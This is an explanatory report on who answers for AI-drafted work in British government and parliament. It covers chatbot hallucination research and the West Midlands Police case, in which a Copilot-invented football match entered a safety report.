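# Human Control of AI-Assisted Work in Government and Parliament: Why a Named Person Must Answer for It

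## Who answers for public work, and what AI changes

Officials, ministers and members of parliament now draft a good deal of their written work with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which use large language models to answer requests in fluent text. Most official guidance on the practice centres on the rule that a person remains responsible for whatever is sent or published. That rule is much older than the software and grew out of the way parliamentary government decides who must explain a mistake, and to whom.

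Suppose a junior official in a transport department has until five o'clock to produce a routine two-page briefing on rural bus fares for the minister. She asks Copilot for one, gets it in under a minute, tidies the wording and sends it to her team leader. The team leader, who knows about buses but not this question, changes a heading and approves it. The minister's private office puts the briefing in his evening papers. The next morning, citing a university study, he tells the House of Commons that fares in one county rose 14 per cent after a subsidy ended. Reporters quote him, and a council uses the figure in a bid for money.

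Now suppose that the study does not exist. The chatbot invented it and presented it as fact, an error called a hallucination. The sentence gained authority each time someone passed it on. The official saw chatbot output, the team leader saw a colleague's draft, the minister saw a departmental briefing, and the public heard a minister. Nobody lied, but quite possibly nobody checked either, since each reader had a decent reason to think that an earlier one had.

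### How much of this goes on

Many ministerial briefings probably begin in a chatbot, though nobody counts them. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, the British trade union for public-service managers and professionals, in August and September 2025. Sixty-three per cent had used AI themselves. Among those who had come across it at work, 75 per cent mentioned processing documents and information and 55 per cent help with writing. These two tasks make up most of the work of preparing a briefing.

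Later figures are higher. *The Alternative People Survey 2026* (Re:State, 2026), a think tank's poll of 1,747 civil servants, put AI use at 82 per cent, up from 30 per cent a year before. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, so part of the increase may come from who chose to answer. The government's own staff survey is far bigger, with 343,961 responses in autumn 2025, but its question was about time saved. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reported that 27 per cent of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 57 per cent in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

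The junior minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in an April 2026 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), that the department uses approved tools such as Copilot to support officials "across the breadth of their work", and that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation. These statements could both be true even if officials sent the minister text written by a chatbot every day. David Black observed in Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* that many civil servants also go outside the approved tools and use ChatGPT on their personal phones, where their employer is unlikely to have any record of what they asked.

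Some of the best evidence of AI use in parliaments comes from the texts themselves. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell human prose from chatbot prose. They ran it on Swedish parliamentary motions and British written statements, which ministers use to put announcements on the parliamentary record. It flagged at least one paragraph in 15 per cent of the British statements from the first four months of 2026, and in 9 per cent of the Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session. It also flagged 2.4 per cent of British statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a fairer British estimate for 2026 is around 13 per cent. They found no disclosure of AI use in the texts from either country.

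The British texts in the study are written statements, which officials normally draft and ministers issue, so they passed from officials to ministers as the bus-fares briefing did. Press notices about the study call them motions, which would suggest that individual MPs wrote them.

Parliamentary staff are also adopting AI tools. Westminster plans to have 1,000 active users of the full version of Copilot by April 2027, according to Davies's *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (2026). Worldwide, 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI, according to preliminary figures in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of 183 national parliaments. Williamson's *AI in parliaments* had put the share at 29 per cent, citing the IPU's 2024 report.

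### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday English these words are nearly interchangeable. In the bus-fares case they land on different people.

Responsibility is the duty to do a task properly, which includes checking what a chatbot produced. The official was responsible for the draft, and her team leader was responsible for approving it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a piece of work to someone who can impose consequences. The minister owes the Commons an explanation even though he never used a chatbot, and the official owes one to her managers. Liability is exposure to a legal remedy or penalty, such as damages, a quashed decision or a disciplinary finding.

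Liability for the official's mistake depends heavily on how the text is used. If the minister states the false figure in the chamber, he can't be sued for it, because parliamentary privilege stops courts from penalising what anyone says in parliamentary proceedings. He still has to correct the record, and he could lose his job if MPs conclude that he misled them on purpose. If the same sentence appears in a letter refusing a bus company its subsidy, the company can apply for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully and may set the decision aside.

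### From the official to the voter

In a parliamentary system, officials answer to a minister, usually through several layers of managers. The minister answers to parliament, and members of parliament (MPs) answer to voters. Each of these relationships works because someone can ask a question and act on a bad answer. Managers can discipline officials, MPs can summon ministers to explain themselves and, in the end, bring down a government, and voters can elect someone else. But voters can't question the official who wrote a briefing, so they depend on MPs, ministers and managers to do it for them.

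A backbench MP has a shorter chain of accountability, since an assistant drafts the speech and the MP answers for it at the next election. Williamson argues that MPs and their staff should continue to make final decisions, and that MPs should remain fully accountable for anything they decide with AI assistance.

British law has a doctrine, the Carltona principle, that closely fits the chain. In 1943 a company called Carltona, whose factory the government had requisitioned, objected that an official had taken the decision when the law gave the power to a minister. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection. It said ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no Minister could ever personally attend to them", as Illingworth quotes the judgment in *Medieval institutions*. Under the principle, as the UK Supreme Court restated it in 2020, responsible officials of a department normally exercise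 the minister's powers and duties under the minister's authority. Policy Exchange, a think tank, adds that the minister is responsible to Parliament for what officials decide in his name.

The principle still applies. In *Rewiring the state and the future civil service*, a lecture she gave as head of the civil service, Romeo (2026) called it the core principle under which the service operates, and said that civil servants have no legal personality separate from the minister's. An official's decision is therefore legally the minister's, and the minister cannot disown it by pointing out that an official made it.

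There are exceptions, and one emerged only after 45 years. In the 1970s the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, under a custody order, and a court convicted him in 1975 of trying to escape. Decades later he learned from newly released government papers that there had been doubts at the time about whether his detention was lawful. As Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) recounts, the Supreme Court ruled that the detention was unlawful because the Secretary of State had not personally authorised the order, and it quashed his convictions. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* (2020) warned that people might now challenge a significant number of officials' decisions as having no legal effect. Whatever the ruling's wider effect, the judges looked at which person had considered the case and did not accept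 "the government" as an answer.

### Why a chatbot cannot hold a place in the chain

The 1943 court also said that a minister who gave important work to an official too junior to do it competently would have to answer for that choice in Parliament. A chatbot is not an official, so the Carltona principle gives it no power to decide anything in a minister's name. An official may use one, as she may use a spreadsheet, and the decision is still hers and in law the minister's. It is harder to say how much of the thinking she can hand over before the decision stops being hers, and the 1943 court had no reason to consider that question.

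If the official asks Copilot why it cited the study, she will get an apology and a newly generated explanation, which can be as false as the citation was. Copilot has no duty to tell the truth, as a witness before a parliamentary committee does. Managers cannot discipline a chatbot, claimants cannot sue it, and voters cannot remove it from office. The company that sells it could more plausibly be held responsible, and a department might conceivably have a claim against its supplier, but the supplier did not choose to put that sentence in front of a minister. The IPU's *Ethical principles*, guidance for parliaments, states that AI systems are not responsible for their actions and that it should be possible to identify the people who are.

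Naming the department as responsible is not enough, although it can apologise and it or its minister is the proper defendant in a lawsuit. Only the person who approved the page can tell a committee whether they opened the study before approving it. If no one's name is on the approval, an inquiry must first establish who handled the document, and people who never expect to be questioned personally have less reason to check carefully.

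Senior officials from 23 parliaments reached a practical version of the same view when they met in Rome in May 2026. The IPU reports that explicitly naming five functions (user, decision maker, coordinator, product owner and enabler) helped prevent gaps in responsibility. Each function "needs an owner", but none has to be a new job title.

The accountable person is the identifiable human who approves AI-assisted work and answers for it. The danger is that the most junior person available will be named. The official with the five o'clock deadline did not choose the software, set the deadline, or decide that one more reader would be enough. Holding someone accountable is fair only if that person has the authority to send the work back.

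### What a person can stop

Human control is a person's real ability to check, change or reject AI output before it has effect. It is separate from accountability. The minister, for example, was accountable for the bus-fares figure but had almost no control over it. The IPU distinguishes three arrangements for supervising AI, which are easiest to tell apart by what each allows a person to stop.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect and can stop a single item, such as a briefing or letter. The IPU rates this as the highest level of control but says it is not always feasible when a system works very fast or handles very large volumes.

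When a human is on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being developed, then monitor it once it is running and step in when necessary. Davies describes an assistant that was built for one MP but never put into live use. It was meant to sort incoming emails, automatically forward requests for help to a caseworker, and draft replies to campaign letters. If it had gone live, the MP's staff would have been on the loop for the sorting. They could have stopped it after noticing a pattern of mistakes, but by then the first few constituents' emails would already have gone to the wrong place. A human could still have been in the loop for the drafts if someone read each one before sending it.

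A human in command looks beyond individual outputs to the system's wider legal, social and ethical effects, and can in practice stop its use altogether. The IPU advises parliaments to give a specific post or body the authority to withdraw a system that fails to meet set standards. Westminster has already done something similar, pausing the full rollout of Copilot after trials showed that the tool might show users documents they should not see, possibly including privileged parliamentary material.

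Having a human in the loop at every stage, as the minister's briefing did on paper, does not ensure human control. A team leader who receives forty pages at six o'clock for a seven o'clock deadline is in the loop but has very little control.

### Why governments want a person in control

The usual reasons for making a named person answer for public work concern error, law and reputation. Chatbots make mistakes that look right, and Minerva Suvanto, in Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026), points out that polished, persuasive text makes even its own writers more likely to miss them. People and public bodies are legally responsible for what they issue, whatever software drafted it. Errors that become public also damage reputations and careers, and the public is already wary of AI in government. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls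 for greater transparency* (2026) cites an official British survey of June 2026 in which only 4 per cent of respondents would trust AI to make decisions in government. These reasons do not always apply together. An invented study in a Commons speech is an error and an embarrassment, but parliamentary privilege keeps it out of court. A completely accurate letter can still be unlawful if nobody with the power to make the decision made it.

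## How often chatbots are wrong, and why the errors look right

The invented study in the minister's briefing would have looked normal, with a believable surname for its author, a recent year, a sober title and perhaps the name of a real journal. A human forger has to work at such details, but a chatbot produces them without extra effort because it writes false references in the same way as true ones.

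### How a chatbot writes a reference

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probabilities come from training, in which a computer works through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the next token well.

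Suppose the official asks for a study of rural bus fares. After "a study by", the model is likely to produce a surname, especially one that appears in writing about transport. Next comes a year, then a title, which will probably contain "rural" or "subsidy" because titles on this subject do. The training text contained millions of references in this format, so the model gets the format right nearly every time, but the content is less reliable. If many documents cited a real study, its title is by far the most likely continuation and the model reproduces it. Otherwise, the most likely continuation is a blend of names and words that often appear together. Unless the chatbot has a search tool, it doesn't look anything up.

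The errors researchers find fit this account. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took passages from medical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of the 7,581 answers that identified a real paper, 97 per cent gave the right journal and 96 per cent the right year, but only 52 per cent gave the right list of authors. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were fictional. Citations often name only the first author, so the co-authors' names probably appear much less in training text.

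Following the link can also fail to expose an invented reference. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health. It attached a DOI, the permanent number that identifies an article, to 33 invented references, and 21 of those numbers led to real articles about something else. A hurried reader who sees a real journal page may well stop checking.

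A blacklist of known fake citations would hardly help. In 50 of the passages that Topaz and colleagues used, the published paper itself cited a source that did not exist. The models rarely repeated those fakes and generally made up new ones.

### Why it guesses instead of leaving a gap

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Its argument covers both how models learn and how developers test them.

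They begin with the base model, which is the model after the first stage of training, before a company turns it into an assistant. They point out that writing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones. They prove that a base model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of missorting statements, less some corrections. No method can reliably sort statements about some facts, because those facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from their name. Einstein's birthday appears in a great many documents, but an obscure person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

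For facts of this kind the result takes a more exact form. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of facts that appear exactly once among them, divided by N. E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. With a billion examples, each of the two middle terms is about half a percentage point. So if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get roughly 20 per cent or more of birthdays wrong, even if every training document was accurate.

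Facts that appear only once in training matter because they indicate how many facts never appeared, and the model can only guess at those. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher whose notebook is full of species recorded only once should expect to see new species tomorrow, and the share of single sightings is a good estimate of how often that will happen.

Public administration depends on facts like these. For example, only one council paper, or none, may record what happened to a county's bus fares after a subsidy ended. Linardon and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small sample: GPT-4o invented 6 per cent of its references on major depression, which has a huge literature, and 29 per cent on body dysmorphic disorder, which is much less familiar.

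Developers could still train the finished chatbot to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while a blank scores zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence target in the question. With a target of 90 per cent, a right answer would still gain one point but a wrong answer would lose nine, so guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 90 per cent.

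The first half of this argument is a theorem, but it covers only base models. Kalai and colleagues themselves reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The second half is harder to assess, because they show that the tests reward guessing but not how much of the guessing in finished chatbots comes from the tests.

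Topaz and colleagues' results suggest that developers can choose to make chatbots decline more requests instead of inventing references. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52 per cent of requests on the ground that it could not supply reliable details. One smaller Claude model declined 15 per cent, and the other 24 models each declined less than 3 per cent. But 21 per cent of the references Opus 4.8 did supply were still invented.

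### What web search fixes

Many chatbots can now search the web. The model can then take facts from the pages it finds instead of relying on its training, and the reader gets links to follow. Search prevents much of what chatbots would otherwise make up, but some of the links are also made up.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 links from ten systems, mostly models from 2025 or earlier. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of it. The archive has gaps, so a few of these links may once have worked. Between 3 and 13 per cent of links were counted as invented, depending on the system. The average rate was 10.7 per cent for "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and 4.8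 per cent for chatbots that run a quick search. Long reports do not always have a high rate, however. Google's agent gave 113 links per question, of which 13.3 per cent were invented, but the rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5 per cent.

Dead links are also easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell below 1 per cent for all three, down from 16 per cent for GPT-5.1.

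A tool like this can confirm that a page exists, but not that the page supports the sentence above it. Readers who see working links are likely to assume that the pages support the text.

### News answers, 2025 and 2026

The largest test of that second question is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), carried out with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They marked 2,709 answers. The markers did not know which assistant had written an answer, according to DW (2025), one of the public broadcasters that took part.

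Twenty per cent of answers had significant inaccuracies, which is the closest figure to how often the chatbots were wrong, and the four assistants were almost level on this measure. People often quote 45 per cent as the error rate, but that is the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of answers. Either the cited page did not support the claim or there was no source at all. Gemini accounted for much of this, with serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24 per cent.

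Some of the mistakes could easily end up in a briefing. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Asked about bird flu, it reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant errors in them. Perplexity quoted a British union leader as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", when she had spoken of "savage pay cuts". A paraphrase inside quotation marks is very hard to spot, and a minister who read it out would be misquoting a real person. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

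The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent on the BBC's own questions. The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the earlier test used paid versions of three of the four assistants.

Chatbots did better overall in tests from 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate on the more sensitive topics. But chatbots also made mistakes any official will recognise, giving old figures as current and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

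*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings firm NewsGuard, which used questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

Many web pages rebut a famous falsehood, so both training and search favour the truth. A benefit rule that changed last month in Wales lacks that coverage. The 2026 results are therefore weaker evidence about routine departmental work than their good headlines suggest.

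### References, 2023 to 2026

Topaz and colleagues report the most recent large measurement of invented references. Of the 24,518 answers they tested from 26 models, 55 per cent named a paper that does not exist. For the five models released in 2026, 35 per cent of answers named a non-existent paper and 32 per cent were right in every detail checked. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every checked detail right in 55 per cent of its answers. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover models released since.

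This is a harsh test, because the models had no web search and had to fill one particular gap. In 50 of the 69 passages the original reference was itself fake, so there may have been no obvious right answer. These conditions mean that comparisons with older work can mislead. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) combined six early studies and found that 51 per cent of 732 references were invented. Linardon and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o was 20 per cent, but GPT-4o was writing whole reviews and could cite whatever its training had covered best. A rise from 20 to 35 per cent between these studies would reflect differences in the tasks more than differences in the models.

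Published work is far more accurate than raw chatbot output, because people choose and sometimes check what they use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Some references fail to match any database for ordinary reasons such as bad formatting, so they counted only the increase over the failure rate from before chatbots. By August 2025 that increase was 0.27 per cent of references in a large archive of medical journal articles, and 1.91 per cent in a collection of working papers in social science and law, which are closer to policy writing. Zhao and colleagues expect government reports to be worse than scientific papers, because they lack science's indexes and layers of editorial review. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested it yet.

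### Summaries of official documents

Officials may well use chatbots more often to summarise documents than to find sources. Summarising is easier in one respect, because the document is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to recall its contents. The model can still leave things out or garble them.

In the trial that people cite on this, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, worked with Amazon's cloud business between 15 January and 16 February 2024, according to the trial account quoted by interest.co.nz. Meta's Llama2-70B model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. It was told to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Reviewers who did not know AI was involved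 marked the human summaries about twice as high, Riotact (2024) reported. The AI summaries scored lower on every criterion, and ASIC concluded that using them could make more work for its staff, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*.

Llama2-70B came out in 2023, and no department would choose it today. Unfortunately, no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with a 2026 model on official submissions, though the trial was cheap and its design was sound. The broadcasters' study hints at the errors that might remain. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. A current model would very probably beat Llama2-70B by a wide margin, but it might still occasionally present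 the reason for a policy as one of its rules.

### How often people get it wrong

Human authors also often cite sources that do not support their claims. *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) checked 250 random citations from leading journals and found that a quarter of them did not support the claim. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled earlier studies of the problem in medicine. The overall error rate across 28 studies was 25.4 per cent, according to the online digest *Citation accuracy*, and the rate of major errors, in which the source did not fit the claim at all, was 11.9 per cent.

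So it isn't clear that chatbots misrepresent real sources more often than scientists do. The broadcasters' 31 per cent is a rate per answer, and one answer can contain several citations, whereas the human figures are rates per citation.

Chatbots also invent sources. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references they could not match was steady until late 2022 and then climbed. A separate audit by Topaz's group, published in *The Lancet*, found the same rise in medicine. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the audit found a non-existent work cited in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These rates are much lower than Zhao and colleagues' would imply, partly because the *Lancet* team counted only references it could individually identify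 as fakes.

An invented study also does a different kind of damage from a misread one, because opponents can't open it and dispute the briefing's reading of it. They can only ask how it got into the briefing.

### Sixty-seven references

South Africa's draft AI policy, which the government withdrew over invented sources, had a bibliography of 67 entries. Suppose that each entry in a list of that length has a 1 per cent chance of being false, independently of the rest. The chance that any one is sound is 0.99, and the chance that all of them are is 0.99 multiplied by itself 67 times, or about 0.51. The chance of at least one false reference is therefore

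1 − 0.99^67 ≈ 0.49

An error rate that sounds tolerable for a single reference gives the whole document an almost even chance of containing a fake. The same calculation gives a 17 per cent chance with Zhao and colleagues' rate for medical journals, and 73 per cent with their rate for social science and law. These error rates are all for finished papers. Someone who pasted in 67 references from a chatbot that had no web search would be almost certain to include at least one fake, even at 10 per cent, the lowest rate in Topaz and colleagues' test.

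Real errors are not independent, though, because one person tends to compile a whole list with one chatbot and one set of habits, on a subject that the training text covered either well or badly. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers whose papers contained invented references had markedly fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, so inexperience probably plays a part as well. Invented references were clustered in the *Lancet* audit, which found 2,564 papers with one or two and 246 with three or more, according to *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). If that many fakes had been spread at random across 2.5 million papers, no paper should have had three. One paper on bladder surgery had 18 fakes among its 30 references.

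When fakes cluster in a few documents, a given document is less likely to contain any, but those that do will contain more. In an extreme case, 19 bibliographies out of 20 are clean and the twentieth comes from an unchecked chatbot that invents a fifth of its references. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance that a given list contains a fake drops from 49 per cent to 5 per cent, and a list that has any will have about 13.

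Actual practice lies between these cases. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references failed to match, and that papers in which half or more failed remained rare. They describe many authors each letting a few through. An editor who finds one false reference in a list of 67 therefore can't tell from that alone whether there are a dozen more, and has to check the other 66.

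## West Midlands Police and the football match that never took place

On 24 October 2025 officials in Birmingham met to consider a police report about an approaching football match. The report ran to eight or nine pages and included a false claim that the visiting team, Maccabi Tel Aviv, had last played in Britain against West Ham United in November 2023. The two clubs had never met, and Microsoft Copilot had invented the match. The report also contained other false statements. By the end of January the chief constable of West Midlands Police had twice given MPs a wrong explanation of the error, corrected himself in writing and retired. A parliamentary committee, an inspectorate and a police watchdog have looked into the case, so there is an unusually full record of how the false claim spread and who had to answer for it.

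### How the supporters came to be barred

Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv at home on 6 November 2025. The police expected protests about the war in Gaza, and they knew of serious disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi had played Ajax. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) draws on Dutch official accounts of that disorder, in which some Maccabi fans caused trouble first and some local people responded with antisemitic violence.

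Councils in England consult a safety advisory group about events like this. Its members come from the council, the police, the organisers and other bodies. Guidance from the SGSA, the Government's adviser on sports-ground safety, says in *Does a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) make decisions?* that the group makes no decisions itself but helps the council meet its legal duties. The council issues the ground's safety certificate and can attach conditions to it.

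In a large police operation, a gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander plans the tactics and bronze commanders carry them out. At first the West Midlands commanders planned to host the visiting fans. They changed their minds after 1 October, when a chief inspector spoke online to three Dutch commanders who had policed the Ajax match. Nobody recorded the call. The chief inspector took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and disposed of the originals. Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate, told the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that he could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said, partly because the notes no longer existed and people's accounts varied.

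The silver commander briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October, and Cooke found nothing materially wrong with what he told it. The next day the gold commander asked the group to review whether away supporters should attend. On 9 October the group's chair wrote back asking for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander's reply of 10 October contained several false statements about Amsterdam. The group met again on 16 October, heard another oral briefing and advised that Maccabi supporters should get no tickets. Its chair passed this advice on to Aston Villa the same day, and the Prime Minister publicly called it the wrong decision.

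After that the group agreed to look at the question again, and the chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing. It had to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The silver commander prepared the report, which contained the invented match, and it reached the group in time for the meeting on 24 October, eight days after the group had first advised the ban.

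### Eight statements that did not stand up

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, and he presented them as examples.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last UK match was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200; they recalled mentioning 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
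| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans deliberately targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
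| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver; fans also damaged other vehicles |
| They threw innocent people into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Seven of these errors make the trouble in Amsterdam look larger or the Maccabi fans more dangerous, as one would expect from people who had already made up their minds. The error about the West Ham match is the only exception. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of accepting too readily whatever supports an existing belief, had affected both the police assessment and how forcefully officers presented it. He found no evidence that antisemitism had played any part.

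The false figure of 5,000 officers was produced by a person without the help of software. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that it was the silver commander's professional assumption about the total over three or four days, but the report presented it as fact. When the committee's chair, Dame Karen Bradley, asked whether anyone had checked the number with Amsterdam, he said no one had.

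### From a search box to the advisory group

In a letter to the committee dated 15 January 2026, Guildford (2026) explained how the false match got into the written report. On 5 September the force's Intelligence Manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom, and emailed the result to the silver commander that day. The silver commander noted it in his plan. On 17 September the Intelligence Manager included it in a briefing to the first gold command meeting. It went into the written report 48 days after the search, and apparently nobody had looked up the fixture in that time.

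A dedicated football officer had also searched Google. Guildford had told MPs a few days earlier that officers first checked the national police football system, which holds reports on previous matches, and found nothing. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, confirmed at the same hearing that the system had no record of incidents involving Maccabi in Britain. Paul Kohler, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested that the lack of records was itself the answer. If officers file reports on matches where something notable happens, an empty result is mildly reassuring. But it also looks like an unfinished search, and anyone who continues the search with a chatbot will usually get a result.

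The fixture Copilot invented was quite plausible because it combined a real club and a real date with the wrong opponent, much as invented references combine real surnames with likely titles. Lord Mann, the Government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs on 1 December that West Ham did play on 9 November 2023, but against Olympiacos of Greece, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. Maccabi also had a European match around that time, against a Ukrainian team. Mann was well placed to notice the error because he had been at Maccabi's actual last match in England, against Chelsea.

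A phone call to the Metropolitan Police would have exposed the mistake, because they would have policed any match at West Ham and known how the Maccabi fans behaved. Kohler asked why nobody had rung them, and Guildford replied that he believed the item was irrelevant. That is a poor answer, because a risk assessment that mentions the last visit should also cover what happened at it. Cooke also noted that the force consulted only the Dutch police, and apparently not forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently.

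The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for testing this sort of material, but Cooke found that some of the information in the report had not passed through it, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had taken no part in preparing the report. He concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

### What the chief constable told MPs

Guildford first gave evidence on 1 December. He volunteered that the West Ham reference was "completely wrong" and said he had been told it came from "social media scraping". Kohler asked whether officers had done an AI search and put the result in the report. "No, not at all," Guildford answered. He added that the error had made no material difference to the document.

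The Home Affairs Committee called Guildford back on 6 January. In its *Oral evidence* (2026), Kohler asked whether he still maintained that no AI tools had been used. Guildford said he did. He said that he had a note on the subject and that the force had "got to the bottom of" the matter, and he told the committee, "We do not use AI." This time he said an officer had "basically googled" the fixture. Bradley asked whether he meant Google's AI function, and Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable who had taken over as gold commander on 17 October, also told the committee that "AI was not used".

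MPs had now heard two explanations, and both were wrong. Guildford had also told Cooke's inspectors that the force used no AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee from the force clearly told the inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

Guildford said he learned this on Friday 9 January. He wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise, saying that he had honestly believed what he said and had relied on advice. In a letter of 15 January, he added the dates of the search and the briefings.

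### A week in January

Cooke sent his letter to the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, on 14 January. She told the Commons that day that she no longer had confidence in Guildford but could not sack him, westmidlands.news reported. That power belongs to the local police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force.

The commissioner, Simon Foster, told MPs in December that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch official report that contradicted it. The committee concluded that he had appeared to put defending the chief constable ahead of holding him to account, until new information made that defence impossible. For some weeks, then, the minister wanted a change but had no power to make it, and Foster, who had that power, seemed unwilling to use it.

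In his letter of 15 January, Guildford still promised to address the concerns. He retired later that month, citing a "political and media frenzy", according to Local Government Lawyer. Wood (2026) reported in July, in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*, that he left with almost £60,000.

### What the committee found

In their report, published on 22 February, the MPs agreed with Cooke about confirmation bias and found that the police had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on the information they received, including false information generated by AI. They also cited confidential evidence that went well beyond the West Ham match. It indicated that some of the force's key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam had originated in a Copilot query. Senior officers then repeated these claims to the advisory group and to the committee itself.

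The committee understood that some of the questionable information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October came from an AI search. That letter included the claims that people were thrown into the river and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities. The committee also described the false claims about Maccabi fans in the later written report as partly generated by AI. It did not identify the source of each sentence in either document.

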